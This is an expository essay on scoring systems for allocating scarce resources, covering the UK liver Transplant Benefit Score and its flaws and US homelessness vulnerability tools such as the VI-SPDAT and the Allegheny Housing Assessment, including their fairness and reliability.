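Before 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went to the nearest transplant centre, which gave it to the sickest suitable patient. In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, asked a working group for a system that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined it. The group simulated ranking patients by need, by survival after transplant and by the difference between the two, and chose the last method.

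NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current procedure. For a liver from an adult donor who has died of brain injury, it runs roughly like this:

1. Staff first offer the liver to patients who need one within days, then to a few other groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who need a liver and a heart or lung together.
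2. If nobody in those groups takes it, a computer randomly chooses one of two lists. There is a 90% chance that it picks the main list, which covers chronic liver disease and the most common liver cancer.
3. The computer removes anyone on that list with an incompatible blood group or a weight more than 20 kg above or below the donor's.
4. For each remaining patient, a model predicts survival over the next five years with this liver.
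5. Another model predicts the same patient's survival over the next five years without a transplant.
6. The computer subtracts the second figure from the first. The result is the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). Staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score, whose hospital has 45 minutes to reply, and then work down the list.

Let S_with(t) be the predicted chance that the patient is alive t years from now with the liver, and S_list(t) the chance without it. In slides for hospital staff, NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the area between the two curves over five years:

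TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_with(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_list(t) dt

Each area is the number of years the patient can expect to live out of the next five. Nobody can score more than five years, or about 1,826 days.

The models use 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood results and type of liver disease, and 6 about the donor. The first version modelled survival on the waiting list using 4,827 UK registrations between 2006 and 2012. It had the same problem as Allegheny County's housing score. Hospitals had generally given livers to the sickest patients, so those patients' records of life without a transplant stopped just when their risk of death was highest. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, explains that the statisticians reweighted the records much as the county's analysts did, which left wide margins of error.

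The records contain the least evidence about years three to five, because few patients are still waiting after two years. For the October 2022 update, the statisticians estimated that part of the curve using other registries and clinical knowledge. Even so, the scheme calculates each score to five decimal places. Two patients whose scores differ by a day or two are in practice tied, and a lottery would do the least harm in such cases.

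The scheme does use a lottery, but to decide which of two lists gets each liver. The second list is for people with rarer complications, called variant syndromes, that can make life miserable without making death likely. One patient told the charities that responded to a later review of the scheme that constant itching had made sleep almost impossible. Ranking by added survival would keep such people near the bottom. The scheme instead gives their list a 10% chance of each liver, about their share of new registrations, and ranks them by waiting time. The two kinds of patient never compete directly, so the scheme does not need a way to weigh severe symptoms against months of added survival.

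### What a five-year horizon hides

Suppose one liver would suit both Fay, who is 30, and Gus, who is 65. On average, Fay would live another 30 years with the liver and 3 years without it, and Gus would live another 15 years with it and about 0.8 years without it. For simplicity, suppose each person's yearly risk of death stays constant.

| Horizon | Years Fay gains | Years Gus gains | Who comes first |
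|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.2 | 3.5 | Gus |
| 10 years | 5.6 | 6.5 | Gus |
| 20 years | 11.6 | 10.2 | Fay |
| Lifetime | 27 | 14.2 | Fay |

With the liver, Fay would live for 4.6 of the next five years and Gus for 4.3, since most people of either age survive that long after a transplant. Gus scores higher because he would die much sooner without it. The score doesn't count the years Fay would gain after the fifth, and she would still score lower than Gus if it covered ten years.

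There is still a case for putting Gus first, because Fay is more likely to survive until the next suitable liver. Suppose her chance is 80% and his is 30%. Together they gain about 36 years on average if Gus goes first, and about 31 if Fay does. Persad and colleagues' objection to treating the sickest first applies here, because the next liver could also go to somebody else. Putting Gus first makes it 50 percentage points more likely that the second liver also goes to Fay or Gus instead of another patient. If that other patient would gain more than about nine years, putting Fay first saves more years in total. That threshold is fairly low, since Fay and Gus would each gain more.

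These calculations add up years of life. An official who wanted the fewest deaths on the waiting list would choose Gus. The working group's brief was to achieve both few deaths and long survival, and a five-year horizon makes the two aims look more compatible than they are.

### Fewer deaths on the list

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, studied the scheme's first two years. In that time, staff offered 68% of livers from brain-dead donors through the score. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer from the day they joined it, and survival after transplant did not worsen.

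The longer-term figures are more mixed. *National liver offering scheme at 5 years* (Taylor, Rowe and Thorburn, 2023) reports that in every year of the scheme except 2020–21, at the height of the pandemic, the death rate in the first six months after listing was lower than in the year before the scheme. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of listing, depending on the year they joined, whereas 10% to 11% did before the scheme. One-year survival after transplant did not change significantly.

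No country has run a randomised trial of the score, and the scheme introduced the TBS at the same time as a national list, which let a patient in Newcastle compete for a liver donated in London. A national list would probably have prevented some deaths however it ranked patients, because the sickest patient in the country is usually sicker than the sickest patient nearby. Over the same years, surgeons also changed which livers they were willing to use.

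The score only partly determines who receives a liver. Hospitals can turn down an offer if the liver does not suit the patient, and 69 patients were offered 11 or more livers, including one who was offered 34. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to local centres, whose doctors choose the patient themselves. These livers accounted for about a quarter of all transplants in the first ninety months.

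### Cancer patients and younger patients

The scheme ran into trouble with cancer patients almost immediately. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the problem, and *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues) explains the cause. If two patients were identical except that one also had cancer, the score predicted that the patient with cancer would live longer on the waiting list. Cancer patients therefore appeared able to wait, and for about three years they rarely received offers of livers.

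A doctor would have spotted the mistake in a single patient, but it was hard to see in the formulas. The designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so neither model contained a term for the effect of having cancer. The mistake showed only when someone ran the same invented patient through both. The original cancer model also rested on only 660 complete records. In a reply in *The Lancet*, Raj and others pointed out that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify making some of them wait, but it does not justify treating cancer as a sign of longer life.

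NHS Blood and Transplant itself noticed the shortage of offers and set up a working group in November 2019, but the revised score did not start until October 2022. Of the cancer patients listed for a first transplant in the scheme's first five years, 13% died or became too ill for one, compared with 10% of all first-time patients. Cancer patients had been better off than others in the US, where they were given special priority, but were worse off under the UK model, which gave them none.

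The problem with age took longer to get attention. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned in the official consultation that counting no more than five years of survival would undervalue transplants for young patients. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

In 2024, several of the researchers who had found the cancer problem modelled the scores of about 1,800 patients from the Scottish transplant unit. Median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for patients aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, it was 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. The older patients' scores were about twice as high, although their liver disease was no more severe by standard measures.

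The gap between the age groups is 598 days without a transplant but only 26 days with one, so nearly all the difference in their scores comes from the model of survival on the list. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need. When help works about equally well for everyone over the period a score counts, ranking people by benefit amounts to ranking them by risk. Allen and colleagues' simulations did favour the TBS over need alone, but the TBS counts survival with and without a transplant only up to five years, so the simulations could not have put much value on a young patient's later life.

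A hepatologist quoted by the *Financial Times* said that nobody under 45, however ill, could score high enough for priority. The Scottish figures support the weaker claim that many younger patients had to become very ill before they scored high enough for an offer, while some older patients could reach that score before they were ill enough to join the list. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives.

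Whether the scheme is unfair to the young depends on the measure. Younger patients wait longer and lose more years of life if they die. But over the first five years, 5% of patients under 25 died on the list or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 11% of those aged 50 or over. Comparing age groups by deaths would therefore support moving livers towards older patients, while comparing them by waiting time would support the opposite.

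A simple rule can disadvantage the young as well. Adults used to have priority over children for hearts from UK donors aged 16 or over, and children waited about five times as long, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Anyone could see from the old rule that children came after adults, whereas patients needed a calculator to see the effect of the liver score.

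### The 2025 review

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient at the centre of the *Financial Times* investigation, learned by accident that a score would decide her place on the list. Officials repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She then found a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team. She tried different values and saw how much her age counted against her. Doctors could not override the score, and there was no appeal.

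In 2025, a committee led by the liver specialist Doug Thorburn reviewed the scheme. In a joint submission (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025), patient charities asked the committee to look beyond five years and to count quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and is typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. Only 5% of those patients died on the list or became too ill, so they seem to do well when only deaths are counted, but many spend years too ill to work. One patient had waited more than three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa.

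The charity's response to the committee's draft report, PSC Support's *NLOS*, sets out several of the recommendations:

- The score should be based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, the UK's equivalent of MELD.
- The score should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority.
- Anyone affected should have a tool for calculating scores.
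- One system should cover cancer and variant syndromes, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

The first recommendation would move the UK back towards ranking by need, seven years after it adopted a benefit score. It makes sense if the benefit half of the score had little effect on the ranking, since a simpler score would then produce a similar list that patients could understand. But the move alone would not fix the problem of age. Fay would still score below Gus on any accurate measure of the risk of dying soon, and taking age out would help her only by making the prediction less accurate. To give her priority because she has more life to lose, someone would have to state that aim and choose a weight for it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest deciding openly how livers should be distributed across ages and building that into the ranking.

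Progress has been slow since then. Manas (2025), the medical director for transplantation at NHS Blood and Transplant, announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe was one of the researchers who exposed the cancer problem. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the scheme as using the TBS. PSC Support had already complained that some agreed adjustments had waited more than five years.

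### Putting the goals into points

US lung allocation makes such weights explicit. From 2005, the US ranked lung transplant candidates by a score that combined predicted one-year survival with and without a transplant, giving double weight to survival without one. In March 2023, OPTN replaced it with a composite score that awards up to 100 points across several goals.

| What earns points | Maximum |
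|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant, over one year | 25 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies | 15 |
| A shorter and easier journey for the organ | 10 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |

To choose the weights, OPTN's lung committee asked patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the goals in pairs. It turned the answers into draft weights, simulated the results and adjusted the draft. The points for living donors reflect reciprocity, and the points for children follow a version of "youngest first". A 17-year-old gets 20 points that an 18-year-old does not. This is a crude way to treat age, but everyone can see the rule and argue about it.

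The first version still disadvantaged people with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors and received fewer transplants after the change than before. OPTN corrected this within the year by giving them more points. Cancer patients in the UK had waited more than four years for a similar correction.

The plan for livers has moved more slowly. In March 2023, OPTN's liver committee agreed that waiting time was not an important factor and should only break ties between patients with the same score (OPTN, 2023). According to OPTN's minutes for that November, members debated how many points each blood type should get before anyone had decided how much blood type should matter. A year after the lung score began, OPTN was still hearing presentations on how to measure urgency, including one on a machine-learning model meant to rank patients better than MELD (OPTN, 2024). Building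 a score takes a long time when a committee has to agree on each goal. Narayanan and colleagues cite the US kidney algorithm, which took about ten years to develop with public participation while a far worse system stayed in place.

### Gaming the score

Transplant centres supply the data on how ill their own patients are, and they have a reason to exaggerate. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that UK centres must send regular updates on every active patient so that the computer can rank patients correctly. A doctor may see a small exaggeration as loyalty to a patient, but it can send a liver to that patient instead of to someone whose doctor reported honestly.

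Before MELD, being in intensive care raised a US patient's priority. The economist Jason Snyder later found that when this stopped counting in March 2002, centres put far fewer liver patients in intensive care, and the drop was largest in areas where several centres competed. Centres had apparently been keeping some patients in intensive care to improve their position on the waiting list. California alone has 21 centres, while the whole UK has seven, which are not financial rivals. Competition may therefore matter less in the UK, as *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* points out.

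Blood tests leave less room for judgement, but scores based on them can still be faked. In 2012, German prosecutors began investigating a transplant surgeon in Göttingen over false records, including reports of dialysis that had not taken place. Under the original MELD rules, two dialysis sessions in a week set a patient's creatinine to 4, whatever the laboratory found. This would raise the patient in the earlier example from a score of 17 to 28. A court acquitted the surgeon in 2015, partly because such manipulation was not a crime under German law at the time. The number of organ donors in Germany fell after the scandal, which left fewer organs for patients at honest hospitals too.

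An allocation body can make a score harder to manipulate by removing factors that hospitals control. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the UK score, so admitting a patient no longer raises their score. Its statisticians had found that this factor helped to predict survival, however, and the sickest inpatients at honest hospitals also lose the increase, so the score may now be slightly less accurate. The UK score still counts fluid in the abdomen, one of the signs that the US dropped in 2002 because doctors differed in how they judged it.

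### What carries over to social services

The easiest practice to copy is letting outsiders test the score. Harrison's calculator let a patient discover in an evening a problem that the scheme's own monitoring had left uncorrected for years. A housing office could publish a similar calculator, so that an applicant could see how her score would change if she were older or had never been to jail. Publishing only the list of inputs would be less useful, because the harm to younger patients came from the choice of a five-year outcome, which such a list would not show.

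Designers should also expect a score to fail some group and plan how to correct it. An office could record outcomes by group from the first month, set a deadline for changes and keep some places outside the ranking. In the UK, local centres have allocated some livers outside the ranking. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for patients whom the score ranks low, and wants centres to keep allocating them until a revised scheme is shown to work. Discretion also has risks, since a caseworker with ten flats to give out may favour people who resemble her.

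Predictions are harder to make outside medicine. Doctors know that a patient with a failing liver will usually die without a transplant and usually live for years with one. The national registry records nearly every death, so both halves of the score predict an outcome that is reliably recorded. No registry counts everyone who loses a home, and nobody can predict nearly as confidently how much a flat will help a particular person. A housing agency that copied the Transplant Benefit Score would be subtracting one unreliable estimate from another. At first, it might be able to safely borrow only the variant-syndrome list, which reserves a fixed share of places for people whose needs the score cannot measure.

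A housing office also has more time to review its decisions than a transplant service does. Surgeons typically transplant a donated liver after about nine hours in cold storage, which leaves no time for a hearing about who should get it. A flat can stay empty for a few days while someone checks the file and hears an appeal from an applicant who missed out.

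## Homelessness scoring and the measurement of vulnerability

When American homelessness services began ranking people for housing, most had only the answers people gave in an interview, often with a caseworker they had just met, whereas transplant doctors could build their scores from blood tests and death records.

### Why communities score homeless people

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds homelessness services through about 400 local coalitions, called Continuums of Care. Who got a home used to depend heavily on who came first, who had behaved well and which caseworker they had. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) describes how HUD changed this. In 2008, HUD began to require central intake and a standard assessment from coalitions that wanted money from a new rehousing programme for families. In 2012, a regulation made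 central intake compulsory for all coalitions. HUD wanted the people in greatest need to come first, but it let each coalition choose its own assessment.

In 2013, the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released a ready-made assessment tool, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). It was free and staff needed little training, according to Homeless Hub (2018), a Canadian research library. By 2015, communities in at least 39 states had adopted it.

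### How answers became points

The VI-SPDAT for single adults has about 35 questions on housing history, risks, daily life and health, and the answers produce a score from 0 to 17. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) lists the recommendation for each score range. The tool recommends no housing help for people who score 0 to 3, and rapid rehousing, which is temporary help with rent, for those who score 4 to 7. People who score 8 or more qualify for an assessment for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with long-term support.

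Suppose a man has slept in a park for two years, has stopped taking his prescribed medicine, cannot keep himself clean and fed, and lost his last room because of his drinking. He gets at least one point for each. If his other answers bring his total to 8, he is a candidate for a permanent home. If he denies his drinking out of embarrassment, he scores 7, and the recommendation is temporary help with rent.

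The tool counts how many kinds of trouble a person reports and mostly ignores how bad each one is. Someone who took four ambulance trips in six months gets one point, the same as someone who took twenty. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* gives the example of a terminally ill cancer patient who had not been homeless for long and so might not have scored highly. The non-profit helping the patient had to ask the Los Angeles homelessness authority for an exception.

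The score also depends on how much applicants trust the person asking the questions. Chantel Jones, who lived in a shelter on Los Angeles's skid row, scored too low for housing the first time. A couple of years later, she answered the same questions for a case manager she trusted more, and talked about her drinking and mental health. Her score went up, and about a year later she moved into a studio flat. The authority had told staff not to volunteer the score or explain how it worked, so applicants could easily hide problems that would have improved their chances of getting housing.

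Evelin Montoya, who matched people to homes in Los Angeles, told The Markup that a few case managers were "notorious" for giving everyone on their caseload a 17. As in liver allocation, the clients of honest case managers lose places to clients whose case managers exaggerate.

### Reliability

A questionnaire is reliable if its questions measure the same thing and if a person gets a similar score whoever asks them. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025) summarises a 2025 study in *Housing Policy Debate* that used records from Utah to test the VI-SPDAT and the longer assessment from which it came, the SPDAT. Answers to the VI-SPDAT's questions were poorly correlated with one another, while answers to the SPDAT's were fairly well correlated. Scores agreed more when the same worker repeated the assessment than when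 a different one did. Agreement fell most when six months to a year had passed, though some of that drop may reflect real changes in people's lives.

A reliable score may still fail to predict outcomes. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool* (Brown, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) covered 1,495 people and found that their total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness services. Allegheny County's analysis that year reached the same result. A study of the version for young people, however, found that scores did predict who became homeless again.

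### The racial gap

Wilkey and colleagues analysed VI-SPDAT scores from the areas around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke, Virginia. Among single adults, the odds of scoring 8 or more were 24% lower for people of colour than for white people. The report describes this as "32% less likely", a figure that comes from inverting the odds ratio. The gap was widest in Roanoke, where the odds were 47% lower. Among families, there was no overall racial gap in high scores.

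Los Angeles had a similar pattern. The Markup obtained more than 130,000 surveys through public records requests and calculated how many people reached the highest-priority group. These are the figures for 2021:

| Age | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

These gaps do not prove that the tool is biased, because a good tool would give white homeless people higher scores if they really were in more danger. To find out whether it is biased, researchers have to compare scores with what later happened to people.

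A team led from the University of Southern California tested the VI-SPDAT in Los Angeles and reported the results in the USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). With service providers and people who had been homeless, the team defined vulnerability as the risk of events such as jail, hospital admission, a psychiatric hold or death. The VI-SPDAT predicted these events little better than a random guess. Black and Latino people generally scored lower than white people even when they were more likely to suffer one of them.

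Using Utah records, Rehn (2026) found in *Chronically Inaccurate?* that people of colour, men, older people and veterans tended to score lower than others, although they often faced greater risks. People of colour were also among the most likely to return to a shelter if they got no housing.

Several things could explain the gap. Dennis Culhane, who studies homelessness at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that stigmatising questions may make black people more reluctant to describe their dealings with doctors and the police. The choice of questions matters too. White single adults were more likely to earn points on 8 of the tool's 16 topics, and people of colour on only 3. One of the eight was failing to take prescribed medicine, and someone who has never been able to see a doctor gets no point for this because they have no prescription.

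The Los Angeles team kept 19 of the tool's questions, reworded most of them and chose new weights. The tool's accuracy rose by 11%, and the team's measure of bias fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for black people and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino people. These results depend on the outcome the team chose. If police arrest black people more readily, counting jail as a sign of vulnerability will make black people look more vulnerable and the old questionnaire look more biased against them.

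### The makers withdraw

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. Moses and Oliva report that OrgCode was worried about communities that relied on the score alone, though it was meant to inform a wider decision, and about staff who used the free version without proper training. OrgCode also cited the questions about race. Both makers' concerns about misuse were reasonable, but busy staff with a list of scores and one vacant flat will probably start at the top of the list whatever the manual recommends.

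Los Angeles kept using the tool because it had no replacement ready, and Santa Clara County, California, was still using it in 2024. Replacing it does not guarantee a fairer score. *Examining Housing Prioritization Scores through an Intersectional and Critical Race Theory Framework* (Fackler, Joseph-McCatty and colleagues, 2026) studied one successor, the Housing Prioritization Tool, in a Midwestern city. White people averaged 25.9 points and black people 21.0. The gap shrank to about 1.3 points once the researchers accounted for gender and other differences between the people assessed.

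### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

Allegheny County dropped the VI-SPDAT, a 45-minute interview, in August 2020. Former clients had told the county that it was long and intrusive and could bring back traumatic memories. The replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, uses records the county already holds, so most applicants can be ranked without describing traumatic experiences.

The first version turned records into a score from 1 to 10 much as the current one does, but it had only three models, which predicted jail stays, psychiatric admissions and frequent emergency-room visits. If an applicant had limited records, a worker also asked the few VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the same events. This survey, called Alt-AHA, also produced a score from 1 to 10, and the county ranked the applicant by the higher score.

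Workers had to use the survey if the county had known the person for less than 90 days, if the person had not lived there consistently, or if they were fleeing domestic violence and might have stayed away from services. Without it, a woman who had just fled domestic violence in another state would have scored very low because the county had almost no records on her.

Cheng and colleagues compared 6,542 assessments of black and white single adults from before and after the change. They counted people as served if a housing provider enrolled them, though enrollment did not always lead to a home.

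| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score before the change | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Served before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Average new score after the change | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Also assessed with the survey | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Served after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |

The new score changed who got help. Before it was introduced, a person's chance of being served was almost unrelated to the risk the new models would have given them. Afterwards, people with higher scores were more likely to be served. Black and white applicants were about equally likely to get high scores, yet the gap in service between them was 3.1 percentage points before the change and 3.8 after it.

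### Why equal scores did not bring equal service

Providers enrolled 30.0% of the white clients who took the survey and 15.4% of the black clients who took it. Combined with the table, these figures imply that providers enrolled about 21% of white clients and 20% of black clients among everyone else, so nearly all of the gap came from the survey takers, whose county records were thin. White clients were twice as likely to take the survey, largely because the county knew less about them.

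Taking the higher score adds to this effect. Among people who had both scores, the two were unrelated. If each score were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, someone with one score would average 5.5 and have a 10% chance of a 10, while someone who kept the higher of two unrelated scores would average 7.15 and have a 19% chance of a 10. Real scores are not spread so evenly, but having a second score still helps, and white clients had one more often. The county could reduce this advantage by ranking people with thin records on the survey alone.

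Eligibility rules also affect who gets housing. Permanent supportive housing gives priority to people who are chronically homeless, which broadly means that they have a disability and have been homeless for at least a year. After the change, 38.6% of white clients and 35.4% of black clients met that definition. White clients were also more likely to report a disability, while black clients were more likely to be veterans, which can qualify them for other housing. Two people with the same score can therefore have very different chances of getting a home, and a fairer model cannot change that. A county that wants to close the gap has to decide how much weight to give a year of homelessness, within the limits set by HUD's rules.

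The evidence on the survey is thin, since only 399 people took it. When Cheng and colleagues accounted for eligibility and other differences, the racial gap in that group was no longer statistically significant, though mostly because the estimate became less precise. The pandemic also changed the county's housing programmes that year. Vaithianathan co-wrote the paper, which discloses that she led the development of the score.

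### Which harms to count

Moses and Oliva recommend that any new assessment start from a clear definition of vulnerability. The tools in use do not share one:

| Tool | Where the information comes from | What a high score is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | The person's own answers | Many kinds of trouble at once |
| Allegheny's first version | County records, or a survey | Jail, psychiatric admission or repeated emergency visits within a year |
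| Los Angeles's revised tool | The person's own answers, with weights based on county records | Jail, hospital, a psychiatric hold or death |

Allegheny County's three events all cost the public money, a feature that has little to do with suffering. They are practical choices because they are serious, jails and insurers record them carefully, and applicants don't have to confess anything. Some researchers go further and argue for ranking people by cost. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025), Toros and Flaming proposed giving the most intensive help to the homeless people who would otherwise cost public services the most, and spending the savings on everyone else.

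Ranking people by how much they cost public services makes sense for a budget office, and it could help more people in total if the savings appear and go to housing. But it gives low priority to people who suffer without using those services, such as a man who is terrified of hospitals and stays out of trouble under a bridge, or a woman who trades sex for a place to sleep and never calls the police. Adding homelessness as a fourth event, as Allegheny County later did, helps such people only if a shelter or an outreach worker has seen them.

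Asking people directly can reach some people the records miss, but it has the same problems as the VI-SPDAT. No source of information works well for everyone, which is a reason to keep Allegheny's survey despite its effect on the racial gap.

### Matching people to different kinds of help

A homelessness service usually offers several kinds of help, so it can ask which would benefit each person most. For example, an office might have one supportive home and one temporary rent subsidy for two households.

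| | Chance of becoming homeless again with the subsidy | With the supportive home |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 50% | 20% |
| Ivo | 70% | 60% |

Ivo is at higher risk, so a ranking by risk gives him the home, and on average 1.1 households become homeless again. If Hana gets the home and Ivo the subsidy, the average falls to 0.9, because the home reduces her risk more than his. Ivo's risk would rise from 60% to 70% under that allocation.

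In *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019), Kube, Das and Fowler used real records to predict each household's chance of returning to homelessness under each kind of service. They then assigned the existing places so that as few households as possible would return. This greatly reduced predicted returns overall, but a significant fraction of households had a higher predicted chance of returning than under the agencies' actual assignments. Cheng and colleagues add that fairness constraints on this kind of matching can increase the number of returns.

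The predictions came from records of caseworkers' decisions, which makes them vulnerable to confounding. Rehn's Utah figures illustrate the problem. The median time before returning to a shelter was 28 days for people who got no housing voucher, 841 days for people with rapid rehousing, and 1,522 days for those with permanent supportive housing. Housing surely has a large effect, but caseworkers did not choose at random, and some of the people without vouchers may have been the ones nobody could find a landlord for.

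Johnston and colleagues showed a similar system to 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles. Its designers estimated that it would help about 300 more people leave homelessness, an increase of 2%. The interviewers presented two versions, one that gave each racial group the same rate of permanent supportive housing and one that gave each group the same rate of leaving homelessness. A single system is very unlikely to be able to do both.

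The policymakers disagreed about which version was better. One distrusted equal outcomes because the predictions would reflect whom the system had helped in the past. Another objected to equal shares of supportive housing because not everyone needs it. Several were more worried about the data, which they called "horrible", "messy" and "really crappy". One pointed out that staff tick a box when they house someone, but few records show whether the home suited that person. Without that information, a matching system has little evidence of which homes suit which people.

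Twelve of the thirteen still saw some promise in such a tool, provided that people kept the final say. But people can also bend the rules. One policymaker said that when a politician called about a client, staff had to house that person whatever the score. Los Angeles has since moved the matching for supportive housing to a central team, and it now uses the VI-SPDAT to decide who is eligible but no longer to rank people. A single point now matters less for most people but more for anyone close to the cutoff.

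### Helping people before they lose their homes

Prevention programmes have to score people who are not yet homeless, most of whom never will be. A randomised trial in Santa Clara County, California, found that temporary financial help reduced the number of people who became homeless. Other research shows that many applicants who look high-risk keep their homes without help, so programmes try to identify those who would lose their homes without it.

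Klingmann and Gross (2026), in *Serving Highest Needs*, examined 54,769 applications to six programmes elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area between May 2021 and July 2025. Applicants had to have a low income and, in most cases, a recent hardship. They then answered 14 to 20 questions and earned points for circumstances such as living without a lease. Each programme gave priority to applicants who scored above its threshold or had been homeless in the past two years. Of all applicants, 61% got priority, and 54% of those had received money by March 2026.

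Each programme sets its threshold according to its budget. In September 2023, San Francisco raised its threshold from 8 points to 10, and the share of applicants with priority fell from 73% to 60%. A family with 9 points faced the same risk of homelessness as before but no longer qualified for help unless it had recently been homeless.

Black applicants were more likely to get priority (67%) than Asian applicants (49%). Klingmann and Gross warn against reading this as bias in the questions, because risk also differs between groups. Black applicants, for instance, were more likely to have been homeless recently. The order changed somewhat among applicants with priority, of whom 60% of Hispanic applicants received money, compared with 47% of white applicants. Some people had moved, changed their phone number or stopped answering. Only 44% of the applicants with the highest scores were paid,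 though there were just 96 of them. The people at the top of a risk ranking may well be the hardest to reach, so a programme can rank people perfectly and still give much of its money to lower-ranked people.

The largest selection happens before scoring, in who applies, and no scoring rule can help people who never do. In San Francisco, 31% of the low-income renters who spend most of their income on rent are Asian, compared with 17% of applicants. In the five programmes that recorded age, 15% of applicants were 62 or over, compared with 30% of such renters. Some renters who don't apply may be at less risk than their rent and income suggest because they have savings or relatives who can help. Others may not know about the programme, may not speak the language of the form, or may fear the government because of their immigration status.

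Los Angeles County and Allegheny County look for people to help instead of waiting for them to apply. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes Allegheny's model for tenants facing eviction, which he helped build, as a way to contact them proactively. Klingmann and Gross note that staff in Los Angeles have found this kind of outreach very hard. A county could use both application forms and models, since some people never apply and others have no official file for a model to use.

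The Bay Area study shows who received money but not whether it kept them housed. A second phase, now under way, will estimate that by comparing recipients with people outside the programmes.

### The fight over federal money

HUD has meanwhile tried to change what the grants pay for. It had promoted Housing First since 2013, a policy that gives people a home without first requiring them to accept treatment or stop drinking. HUD's *Continuum of Care FAQ* argues that this policy has failed to end homelessness, and promises a focus on self-sufficiency and recovery. In November 2025, HUD announced new rules that would have cut the share of grants available for permanent supportive housing from about 90% to at most 30%, according to Granted AI, a company that covers grant funding.

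HUD reissued the rules on 19 December 2025, but an injunction prevented it from enforcing them (National Alliance to End Homelessness, *FY2025 CoC Program NOFO Full Analysis*, 2025). A federal judge ruled against HUD in March 2026. HUD then published rules for the 2026 grants, which NLIHC criticised for limiting permanent housing and favouring programmes that require people to take part in services. On 7 August, a court struck those down too, on the same legal ground as the previous year's (Legis1). On 16 September, an appeals court let HUD go ahead during the appeal, and HUD set an application deadline of 30 September (NACo, *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program*).

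Annual funding notices cannot repeal the 2012 regulation that requires a central intake system, but they could change what a high score leads to. A coalition with less permanent housing would have to raise its threshold, and some people who now qualify for permanent housing might instead get transitional housing, which lasts at most two years. The change would also affect HUD's annual count, which treats people in transitional housing as homeless and people in permanent supportive housing as housed (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

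Requiring people to take part in services would work against the score's priorities. The VI-SPDAT gives points for untreated mental illness and for drinking that has led someone to lose a home, and people with those problems are likely to find it hardest to keep appointments. A coalition could put them first on the list and then fail to house them because they can't meet the requirement.

### When most people get nothing

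In January 2024, about 75,000 people were homeless in the Los Angeles area. The area had 22,266 permanent homes for them, most already occupied. If 2,000 of those homes came free in a year, they would house fewer than 3% of the people who needed one, even if the ranking were perfect. Eric Rice, who helped lead the work on the city's revised tool, told The Markup that such tools are partly the product of "a failed system" without enough resources.

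Even in a shortage this severe, a score can stop a home from going to whoever has the pushiest caseworker, and it can find a few people who are likely to die without housing. It can also show the public how severe the shortage is. If San Francisco published its threshold every month, along with the number of applicants just below it, voters could see, for example, that a budget cut had raised the threshold from 8 points to 10 and how many families that had shut out.

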